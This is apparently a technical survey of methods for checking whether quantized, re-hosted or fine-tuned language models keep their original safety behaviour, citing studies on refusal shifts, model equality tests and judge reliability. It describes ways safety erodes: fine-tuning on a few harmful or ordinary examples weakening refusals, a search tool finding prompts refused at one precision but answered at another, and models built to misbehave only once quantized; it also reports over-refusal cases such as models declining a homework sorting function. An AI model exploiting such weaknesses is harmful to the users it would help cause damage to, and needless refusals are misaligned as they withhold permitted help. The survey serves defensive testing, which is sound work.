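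The history of the third bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token and added a workaround. Engineers later traced the problem to mismatched precision. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but a compiler setting, on by default, let the compiler convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two calculations that should have agreed on the most probable token then ran at different precisions and could disagree. This was not a miscompilation, because the setting permits the conversion.

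Anthropic rewrote the code in August 2025 and removed the workaround, which exposed a compiler bug in "approximate top-k", a fast operation for finding the most probable tokens. The operation may make small mistakes among the least likely candidates, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The failures also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's test program gave the right answer on an ordinary processor, so comparing this one operation on two types of hardware was enough to reveal the bug.

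Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks and safety evaluations, had not caught the problems. Anthropic says the evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test of whole replies can therefore miss a fault that is obvious in a comparison of a single step. The postmortem describes lower-quality replies but does not report whether any of the bugs changed how often Claude refused harmful requests. Anthropic has since switched to an exact version of the operation and developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions.

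When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can run the model. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi K2 models, created a test for these providers because differences between them were affecting users and benchmark results. The test focuses on tool calls, in which the model asks for an outside program to run, such as a web search. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends Moonshot's set of prompts to a provider and compares its tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

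Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures whether a provider's model calls a tool on the same prompts as the reference, and whether each call has the right format. The first measure is an F1 score. If the provider and the reference each make 100 calls and 80 of them are on the same prompts, the score is 80%. The results for November 15, 2025, show why both measures are useful. All the calls from Fireworks, one of the providers, had the right format, but it made 1,703 calls while Moonshot's service made 1,958. The models ran at temperature 1.0, so some of the differences come from chance. Even Moonshot's own faster service is listed only as at least 73% similar.

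A difference between hosts may come from the model's input rather than from arithmetic. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results using vLLM, another open-source server program. Its main advice is to use an updated chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text that the model reads. The wrong template gives the same weights a different input.

Moonshot AI has since extended its checks, and its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists a mathematics test with long answers, which reveals damage from quantization that short benchmarks miss. These checks measure ability and tool use, but a tester could send each provider a set of harmful requests in the same way.

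### Testing whether a service runs the model it claims

A customer who suspects that a provider has altered a model may be able to see only its replies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect replies to the same prompts from the provider and from a reference copy of the model, and test statistically whether both sets could have come from the same model.

The test compares replies position by position and counts how many tokens match. It then combines three averages:

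distance = (matches between two reference replies) + (matches between two provider replies) − 2 × (matches between a reference reply and a provider reply)

If the provider runs the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. For example, if two replies to a prompt match at 30 positions on average, whatever their source, the distance is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If replies from the same source still match at 30 positions but replies from different sources match at only 22, the distance is 30 + 30 − 44 = 16. To measure how large a distance arises by chance, the team repeatedly drew both sets of replies from the reference model, which is a null comparison.

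The test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts. (A watermarked model slightly favors certain words so that others can recognize its text.) Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each test cost less than a dollar. One service differed from the model it claimed to offer about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

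The team had to decide what counted as the genuine model. Meta's weights are commonly run at both 32 and 16 bits, so a service failed only if it differed from both versions. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the team did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the provider. The tester generates typically 100 replies with a reference model and ranks the provider's reply among them by the reference model's probabilities. If the provider runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to have any rank, so if its replies keep ranking near the bottom, it is probably running something else. The tester must be able to run the reference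 model, not just query it.

*DiFR* (2025) points out that both tests check only whether the replies fit the reference model's probabilities overall. If the provider and the tester use the same random seed, they should make the same random choices, so the tester can check individual tokens, allowing for small numerical differences.

All of these tests can detect changes that don't affect safety. Gao and colleagues could detect brief fine-tuning on computer code even when the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Their test is therefore useful for discovering an undisclosed change, but it doesn't show whether the change made the model more dangerous. A service that passes could still behave differently on harmful requests if the test included none.

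### Voting among developers' models

Without a trusted reference, a tester might compare models from several developers and suspect any that disagrees with the majority, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. This works only if the models' mistakes are largely independent. Knight and Leveson tested separately written programs and found that their mistakes were not. Language models have more in common than those programs did, since their developers use similar designs and probably much of the same training text.

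In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with about 13%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

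Models from the same company and models of similar size agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing the most accurate models for a vote would therefore make their errors more alike. Yang and colleagues found no such overlap in errors among the compilers they tested.

Kim and colleagues studied knowledge questions and ratings of job applicants, so their results may not carry over to refusals. But labeling responses only as complied or refused makes shared errors harder to detect, as a yes-or-no output does for compilers, because any two models that wrongly comply with a request will get the same label.

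Shared errors also affect models used as judges. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark another's answers, the judge gave credit for wrong answers that it would have chosen itself. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company. They recommend checking each judge against known answers separately for every model it marks.

### Disagreement as a sign of an unclear specification

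A disagreement between models can also point to a problem in the rules their developers wrote. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that put two values in conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. The team scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value, and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores.

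They then checked whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the OpenAI Model Spec, using a majority vote of three judge models. All five models failed on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly. If five different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. They found requests where the principle of assuming that the user has good intentions favored helping, while the safety rules favored refusing.

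Some of the disagreement was harmless. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, and some also offered other safety advice. The judges accepted both kinds of answer because the Model Spec does not rank them.

Agreement among models did not prove that they complied with the Model Spec either. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation, because under the Model Spec models should present views from across the range of opinion. One could object that the Model Spec also calls for factual accuracy. A vote among those models would not have flagged the refusals, whether or not they were violations.

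The team also looked for outliers, answers that differed by at least 4 points from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Some were clear faults, such as Grok 4 telling an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Others came from models that were more cautious than the rest, such as three Claude models that declined to simply write a short sorting function for a student's homework. Whether that is a fault depends on how one thinks a model should handle homework, which the other models' answers can't settle.

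These results rely on three judges, any two of which agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, although each had the full text of the Model Spec. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five models under test. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights. For example, the judges disagreed about whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution is inaccurate if everything it includes is correct.

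Gaps of this kind resemble undefined behavior in C, since two systems can respond differently without either breaking a rule. When several answers are acceptable, the closer comparison is unspecified behavior, such as the order in which function arguments are evaluated in C. But when two principles contradict each other, every possible answer breaks one of them.

The C standard lists most of its undefined behavior, and interpreters such as KCC can check whether a program runs into it. Nobody has an equivalent list or checker for a language model's behavior specification. Compiler testers can also discard invalid programs, but a person who sends a language model an ambiguous request has broken no rules and will still get an answer, so the remedy is to clarify the specification.

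Ambiguous requests can also increase churn between a reference and a variant. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that measure, 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that it is unclear to the models whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. A tester who reports ambiguous requests separately can see whether a shift comes from requests that a model should clearly refuse.

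## Does comparing a quantized model with its original reveal safety regressions?

Quantization is the simplest alteration to test, because the original and the copy can receive the same prompts and differ only in their rounding. It is also common, since people who run a chat model on a laptop or phone usually use a 4-bit copy. This copy stores each weight as one of sixteen values and takes about a quarter of the space of the 16-bit original. Often a third party made the copy, and nobody has repeated the developer's safety tests on it.

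Comparisons show that quantized models refuse harmful requests at different rates than their originals. Some refuse more often and others less, and the result for one quantized model poorly predicts the result for another.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya compared the originals of three small chat models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with 4-bit copies. There were two main tests:

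- In the forced start, each model received 562 harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. This measures how easily a model gives up refusing once a reply has begun to comply.
- In the free start, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself.

The 8-bit copies, used as the null comparison, changed 3% to 10% of labels in the forced start without a significant shift. The 4-bit copies changed about twice as many, with 18.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, 18.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 8.0% for Qwen3-4B. The table shows the shifts in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points, according to the judge model.

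| Test of the 4-bit copy | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In Llama-3.2-3B's forced start, the labels changed on 104 requests, 52 in each direction. When Kaya ran the original model twice with random sampling, the two runs disagreed about as often as the original and the copy did.

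The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya's own labels showed a much larger increase of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4).

The human labels support the direction of the shift better than its size. Kaya read both replies to all 101 requests on which the judge had labeled the two models differently, and found only the copy's reply harmful in 34 cases and only the original's in 9. That is a net difference of 25 requests, or 4.4 points. The other 15 points of the shift come from 50 pairs drawn at random from the 461 that the judge had labeled alike. Of those 50 pairs, 25 represented 393 requests, so each counted as about 16, and changing one label could move the estimate by 2.8 points.

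The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), but refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as the original. Kaya therefore concludes that the copy had not become better at recognizing harm. The test of harmless requests had only 210 prompts and was not part of the registered plan, so its results are weaker evidence than the drop in compliance.

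### Mirrored, shuffled and scaled rounding errors

Quantizing a model to 4 bits is one of many ways to change its weights by the same amount. If quantization made a model less safe just by damaging it, other changes of that size should have a similar effect. Kaya tested this by building models with artificial rounding errors.

Suppose a weight is 0.34 and rounding turns it into 0.30, an error of −0.04. The artificial versions change the weight in other ways:

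- **Mirrored:** reverse the error, so the weight becomes 0.38.
- **Shuffled:** keep the same errors but reassign them at random among the 64 weights that the quantizer rounds as a group.
- **Random:** replace the errors with random noise of the same overall size.
- **Scaled:** use half the error, which gives 0.32, or double the error, which gives 0.26.

Kaya ran these versions in the two cases where the real 4-bit copy had shifted.

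| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, and a larger error produced a larger shift. Kaya concludes that the shift's direction depends on the specific pattern of rounding errors rather than on how the model generally responds to a disturbance of that size.

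The conclusion is firmer for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Neither mirrored version differed significantly from the original on its own, although each differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy. All three shuffled versions of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original, by 4.8 points on average, which is almost half the real shift. Six random versions are too few to show how widely such changes can vary. Some of them moved compliance by 6 or 7 points, so even if the changes average out to zero across many versions, they can still matter in the version someone installs.

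The half-size error is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a quality check. It hardly affected how well Llama-3.2-3B predicted the text of harmless replies. The model lost 0.005 on this measure, compared with 0.038 for the full 4-bit copy, and Kaya doubts that an ordinary check would detect the difference. But compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

Kaya then tried other ways of making a 4-bit copy. These included AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the rounded values, and Q4_K_M, a format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted almost as much as the default copy (+4.8 points), but that of Llama-3.2-3B did not shift significantly (+1.0). The Q4_K_M copies of both models changed 11% to 16% of labels, with no clear direction. Q4_K_M uses slightly more bits, but that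 does not explain the difference, because a copy of Qwen2.5-3B in another format with the same 5 bits per weight shifted by +4.1 points.

### Quality scores do not detect lost refusals

Many people check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. Sahil Kadadekar tested this shortcut in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. The study compared 34 copies in llama.cpp's formats, at up to six levels of compression, and 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ.

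Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine of the 45 copies met this definition, seven of them made with AWQ or GPTQ. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 model scored 8.5 points higher on quality than its reference and had a refusal rate 68 points lower. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled a large sample of the replies, none of the nine changed category.

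A copy that holds less information than its original should not score much higher, so something besides the rounding, such as the chat template, may have differed between the two runs. The smaller drops are also uncertain. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, which appears to describe the same set of models, gives 18.3 points as the smallest safety effect its tests could reliably detect, and only five of the nine drops are larger.

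Even so, the main finding agrees with Kaya's. The format that reduced the models' predictive accuracy the most left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behavior unchanged, while Llama-3.2-3B lost the least accuracy and its behavior shifted the most. In Kadadekar's data, each quality measure was positively related to each safety measure in some models and negatively in others, so no single rule could convert a quality score into a safety score.

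To save space, some servers also quantize the KV cache, the memory where a model keeps intermediate results for all the earlier text as it writes a reply. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested the effect on eleven models with up to 72 billion weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed differed by up to four between model families, so the team found no bit width that was safe for all of them.

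Kaya and Kadadekar both looked for a warning sign inside the models. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. Kadadekar found this direction almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including the dangerous ones. Kaya found that real rounding errors shifted the models' activity along this direction in the expected way, but some versions whose behavior had not changed showed the same shift.

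Kadadekar got better results from a simpler sign, the variety in how a copy begins its refusals. Copies that refused less often varied more, and Kadadekar combined four measures of this variety into a score. The score flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and classed 23 of the other 35 copies as low risk. But Kadadekar had calibrated it on these same copies, and using it still requires the tester to collect replies to harmful requests.

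### Why different audits disagree

Other studies are more reassuring. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 replies. For seven of the nine models, jailbreaks and harmful requests succeeded no more often against the 4-bit copy than against the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

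Prasad and Pal made their 4-bit copies with AWQ, the method behind three of Kadadekar's nine hidden dangers. The two results are hard to reconcile if AWQ has a fixed effect on safety. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four quantization methods on Llama and Mistral models, partly with human evaluators, and found that no method was consistently the safest at 4 bits. At 2 bits, vector quantization, which rounds groups of weights to entries in a shared list, did best.

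The results conflict most when two studies test the same model. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell 23 points after AWQ and 21 points after GPTQ. In Kaya's free start, the AWQ copy of a model with the same name did not change significantly, while the GPTQ copy became more cautious, with its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts falling 5.2 points.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

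- **The copies are different.** "AWQ" and "GPTQ" name methods, and the resulting weights also depend on the sample text, the settings and the software. Kaya's experiments show that the direction of a shift can depend on the exact rounding errors.
- **The prompts are different.** Kadadekar's refusal test used plainly harmful requests, while Kaya's free start used jailbreaks. Even on the same jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's shift disappeared when the reply had to begin with "Sure, here is".
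- **The labels are different.** Kadadekar's largest drop for GPTQ was 68 points on the main refusal measure, but no GPTQ copy changed by more than 51 points according to the judge model.
- **The definition of "safe" is different.** A copy that jailbreaks fool less often counts as safe in Prasad and Pal's figures. Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B would count as safe by that definition, although it also refused more harmless requests.

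The studies agree on one format, Q4_K_M. In Kadadekar's data, the refusal rates of the six Q4_K_M copies changed by at most 2.7 points according to the judge, and the rates of Kaya's two did not change significantly. These results are encouraging but don't guarantee safety, because Kadadekar rejected one of the six after further checks and neither study tested a model much larger than 7 billion weights.

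### Which replies change

Most researchers agree that decisions with a small margin are the fragile ones, even when they disagree about the direction of the change. The margin is how far the model's preferred answer is ahead of the alternative. Rounding could reverse a nearly tied refusal but should not change one with a wide margin.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports that Zekun Wu, Swati Dhiman and Adriano Koshiyama found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion, and used the shrinkage to predict how many decisions would change. Across 16 models, their predictions had a median error of 1 percentage point.

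*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) applies the same formula to a small model that chooses among fixed options:

new margin ≈ c × old margin + b

At 4 bits, c was 1.01 and b was −0.43, with a typical scatter of 1.30 around the line. A decision with a margin of 0.3 would end up at about −0.13, so the model would change its answer more often than not. A decision with a margin of 3 would end up at about 2.6, twice the scatter away from zero, and would rarely change. The formula predicted that 4.2% of decisions would change, and 5.4% did. Since c was almost exactly 1, the changes in this model came from the offset b and the scatter rather than from shrinking margins.

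*QuantiBias* (2026) uses margins to explain why quantized models kept refusing openly harmful requests while their answers to open-ended questions became more biased. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, which would give those refusals wide margins, but they rarely train models on subtler kinds of bias. Margins could also explain why Prasad and Pal saw the worst damage in the model that was weakest to begin with.

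Margins help predict how many answers will change, but they do not explain Kaya's shifts. If rounding scattered the margins at random, more replies would switch from whichever side had more small margins. The same model would then shift the same way under any error of the same size, but Kaya's random versions showed no such shift on average. Random scatter could account for at most a third of Llama-3.2-3B's shift. Margins can also underestimate the number of changes. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-3B judged other models' answers, a margin formula predicted that 4-bit rounding would change 23.6% of its decisions, but 37.6% changed.

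That result matters for safety testing too, because the judge may be a quantized model. Kaya's main judge was a 4-bit copy of a larger Qwen model. In *The Vulnerability Window*, rounding a 7-billion-weight Qwen judge to 4 bits changed 6.4% of its decisions but hardly affected its accuracy, because 96 decisions improved and 94 got worse. Errors like these mostly add noise to a comparison, which makes small shifts harder to detect.

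### Searching for prompts that divide two precisions

Most of these studies use a fixed list of prompts. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead search for disagreements, as Csmith's users do with compilers. Their tool, PrecisionDiff, takes a harmful request and looks for a version that a model refuses at one precision and answers at another. They ran it on 50 such requests and reported its success rate.

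| Refused at | Answered at | Average success | Range across four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | FP16 | 84.0% | 68% to 96% |
| BF16 | 16-bit integers | 83.4% | 64% to 94% |
| 16-bit integers | 8-bit integers | 99.5% | 98% to 100% |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between a number's range and its precision. When the team loaded the same model twice in the same format, the two copies gave identical output, so the disagreements came from the change of format.

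Such prompts are hard to find without guidance. In a shorter search on two of the models, PrecisionDiff succeeded on 72% and 68% of requests, while random search and two other unguided methods succeeded on 0% to 8%.

For a compiler tester, one valid program that two compilers translate differently is enough to report a bug, because every valid program has to work and the developers can fix the fault. A prompt found by PrecisionDiff shows only that the two versions of the model have slightly different boundaries between refusing and answering. Any rounding will shift that boundary a little, so a determined search will usually find a prompt that one version refuses and the other answers. The success rate measures how easily the search finds such prompts, not how common they are among the prompts people actually send, which could be one in a hundred or one in a billion.

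The search also doesn't show which version is less safe. When Wang and colleagues searched in the opposite direction, for prompts that a model refused in FP16 and answered in BF16, they succeeded on 52% to 72% of requests, compared with 62% to 92% in the original direction with the same search limit. Searching in only one direction could therefore have made either format look less safe.

Disagreements between a quantized model and its original matter more to developers than to attackers. An attacker only needs a prompt that works on the copy they are attacking, but a developer may have tested the original against particular attacks and assumed that the results carry over to the quantized model. An attacker can also exploit quantization by designing a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it.

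A tester needs a random sample of realistic prompts to estimate how often a difference affects users. Blagojevich and Sunderland calculate that if a test finds no changes in 2,400 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 in every million.

### What to run

The results above suggest the following procedure for a tester who wants to know whether a quantized copy has become less safe:

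1. Test the exact file that people will use. A result for another copy with the same number of bits, or the same method, is weak evidence.
2. Run the original and the copy in the same software with the same chat template. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests of two models that choose among fixed options, changing the software altered 6 to 16 of 2,400 decisions without any quantization. Restarting one server with identical settings altered up to 22. Quantization to 4 bits altered 84 to 139, so these effects could not explain it, but quantization to 8 bits altered as few as 21.
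3. Include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Add a forced start if users can control how a reply begins, as anyone running the model on their own computer can.
4. Run a null comparison.
5. Check the judge's labels by hand, as Kaya did, but with more than 25 random pairs per group if the size of the shift matters.
6. Report both models' rates, the shift with its interval, and the churn.
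7. If the copy will run at a higher temperature, collect several replies per prompt. Prasad and Pal found that temperature made individual decisions much less stable, even where the average success rate of attacks changed little.

The number of prompts depends on the shift the tester wants to detect and on the churn. The standard error of the shift is roughly the square root of churn divided by the number of prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the usual 5% significance level, the shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Since 2.8² is about 8,

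prompts needed ≈ 8 × churn / shift²,

with churn and shift written as fractions. For example, a shift of 5 points with a churn of 20% needs 8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 640 prompts.

| Shift to detect | Churn of 10% | Churn of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 160 |
| 5 points | 320 | 640 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 4,000 |

These are minimums, and the exact McNemar test needs slightly more prompts. The judge's errors raise the number further because they shrink the measured shift. If a true shift of 5 points appears as 3, the tester needs almost three times as many.

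By this formula, Kaya's test of 562 forced-start requests, with a churn of 18%, had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 5 points and would probably have missed a real shift of 3 points. In an early run with only 150 prompts, Kaya could not tell whether a 4-point difference between two versions was real. By the same formula, a test of that size would reliably detect only shifts of about 10 points or more.

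Showing that a copy has not changed takes about as many prompts. If the true shift is zero and the churn is 20%, a tester needs about 690 prompts to have an 80% chance that the whole 90% interval falls within 5 points of zero.

Few labels change on prompts that the original almost always refuses, so these prompts can reveal smaller shifts. Without a forced start, the original Qwen2.5-3B complied with 1.6% of Kaya's 562 plain harmful requests, and the 4-bit copy complied with 4.3%. Of the 19 labels that changed, 17 changed toward compliance, which is very unlikely to be chance. A tester who had decided beforehand to ignore shifts below 5 percentage points would have called the two models equivalent, although the copy complied more than twice as often.

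A tester who compares many copies will also find significant shifts by chance, in about one in twenty comparisons if nothing has changed. Repeating surprising results on new prompts helps identify these. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original, and that of Llama-3.2-3B complied 14.5 points less often. On 400 new prompts, Qwen's increase shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction, while Llama's decrease shrank to 10.3 points but remained clear.

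## Does the comparison still work after fine-tuning or a change of prompt?

People quantize a model to save space, so a tester can treat any consistent change in its behavior as unwanted. But people fine-tune a model to change its behavior, and they write system prompts (instructions placed before a user's messages) for the same reason. Because some differences are then intended, a difference alone is not evidence of a fault.

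Compiler testers have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Le and colleagues required an EMI variant to match its seed program only on chosen inputs and ignored what it did on all others. The tester of a fine-tuned model can't ignore the other inputs, because a change there may be the purpose of the training or a fault, depending on its direction. The tester should write down which changes are acceptable before running the comparison, because someone who has already seen the results can explain almost any change as intended.

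### Rules for permitted differences

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general chat model to make a medical assistant. The parent refuses many ordinary questions about drug doses, and the hospital wants the assistant to answer them. It doesn't want the assistant to give more help with poisoning. The tester sorts the test prompts into groups and sets a rule for the shift in each group:

- **Must rise:** the rate has to go up by at least a stated amount.
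- **Must not rise:** the rate may fall by any amount but may not go up by more than a small margin.
- **Must match:** the rate may not move by more than a margin in either direction.

The table shows invented results for 500 prompts in each group. A rule counts as satisfied only if the whole 90% interval for the shift satisfies it.

| Prompts | Rate | Rule | Reference | Variant | Shift, in points (interval) | Result |
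|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage questions | Answered | Must rise by 20 points | 55% | 90% | +35 (31.2 to 38.8) | Pass |
| Requests for help with poisoning | Complied | Must not rise by over 1 point | 2% | 5% | +3 (1.5 to 4.5) | Fail |
| Other harmful requests | Complied | Must not rise by over 1 point | 4% | 4% | 0 (−0.9 to +0.9) | Pass |
| Everyday questions | Refused | Must match within 2 points | 1.0% | 1.4% | +0.4 (−0.5 to +1.3) | Pass |

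The assistant does what the hospital wanted, but it also helps poisoners more than twice as often as before. A tester who pooled the dosage and poisoning prompts would see the share of answered requests rise from 28.5% to 47.5%, but could not tell that part of the increase was a fault.

Some prompts don't belong to any one group. A nurse and a poisoner could both ask how much insulin would kill an adult. The hospital has to decide how the assistant should respond, and until it does, the tester should report such prompts separately.

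The everyday questions need their own rule because how a model handles harmful requests doesn't predict how it handles harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two behaviors across 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

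Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested two models before and after fine-tuning. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the model developers prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the team reported the share that got the worst score. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised this share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

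The team also used ordinary training data not designed to cause harm. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions and answers about images.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

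The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo before training differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. For each dataset, Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after training, so the rise comes from the training alone. A tester who wants to know what users will experience also needs to compare the parent model, as its developer tested it, with the fine-tuned model under the system prompt it will have in use.

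Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data reduced the damage but didn't undo it. The share was 21.8% with 250 such examples and 22.1% with 1,000.

These models are now old, but later studies have found the same problem. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, after removing safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and tested it on 440 harmful requests. Compliance with these requests rose substantially in every case.

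The size of the rise depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests for one seed and 82% for another, with the same data and settings in both runs. A single comparison can therefore show that a particular fine-tuned model is worse than its parent, but it can show that one training method is safer than another only if the difference is much larger than the variation between seeds.

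Fraser and colleagues also ran something close to a null comparison by fine-tuning the Llama model on its own answers to the training questions. This involves every step of fine-tuning but teaches the model almost nothing new. Compliance rose far less than with the human-written answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it fell. The new content therefore seems to cause most of the damage.

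There are two reasons to be careful with the compliance figures. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the team used those, some of the rise may come from the models learning to answer questions at all. The judge also counted some useless replies as compliance, such as a vague remark about the economy that the Llama model gave when asked for insults to use against a relative at Easter dinner.

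OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini changed in the opposite direction, complying with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on the same data. The team suspects that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model replies. A customer can't see any such safeguards, so a comparison shows only their combined effect with the training.

### Why the medical assistant is at risk

Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals by much. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the danger depends on the change in behavior that training requires as well as on the content of the data. If a model refuses a harmless request and the training data contains a helpful answer to it, training pushes the model toward answering. The model may learn to answer only requests of that kind, or it may learn to refuse less in general.

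To separate the two possibilities, they inserted alarming words into harmless instructions so that Llama-3.1-8B would refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. One version always put the words at the end, and another scattered the same words through the text. The model initially refused 94% of the instructions in the first version and 91% in the second. After training on the first version, it failed to refuse 5% of a separate set of harmful requests. After training on the second, it failed to refuse 69%.

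When the words always come in the same place, the model can learn to ignore that place and otherwise behave as before, but when they are scattered it can't do this, and it learns to refuse less. Scattering a single word had little effect (11%), because the model had refused only 33% of those instructions to begin with. The team trained one model per condition, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 5% and 69% is much larger than the variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found. The 69% includes every reply without a refusal phrase, including any useless ones.

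The hospital's training data would fit this description. It would pair helpful answers with harmless dosage questions that the parent often refuses, and the questions would vary too much for the model to rely on a fixed position. A filter for harmful training examples would remove nothing. This doesn't prove that the assistant would become more willing to help poisoners, but it is a good reason to test for it.

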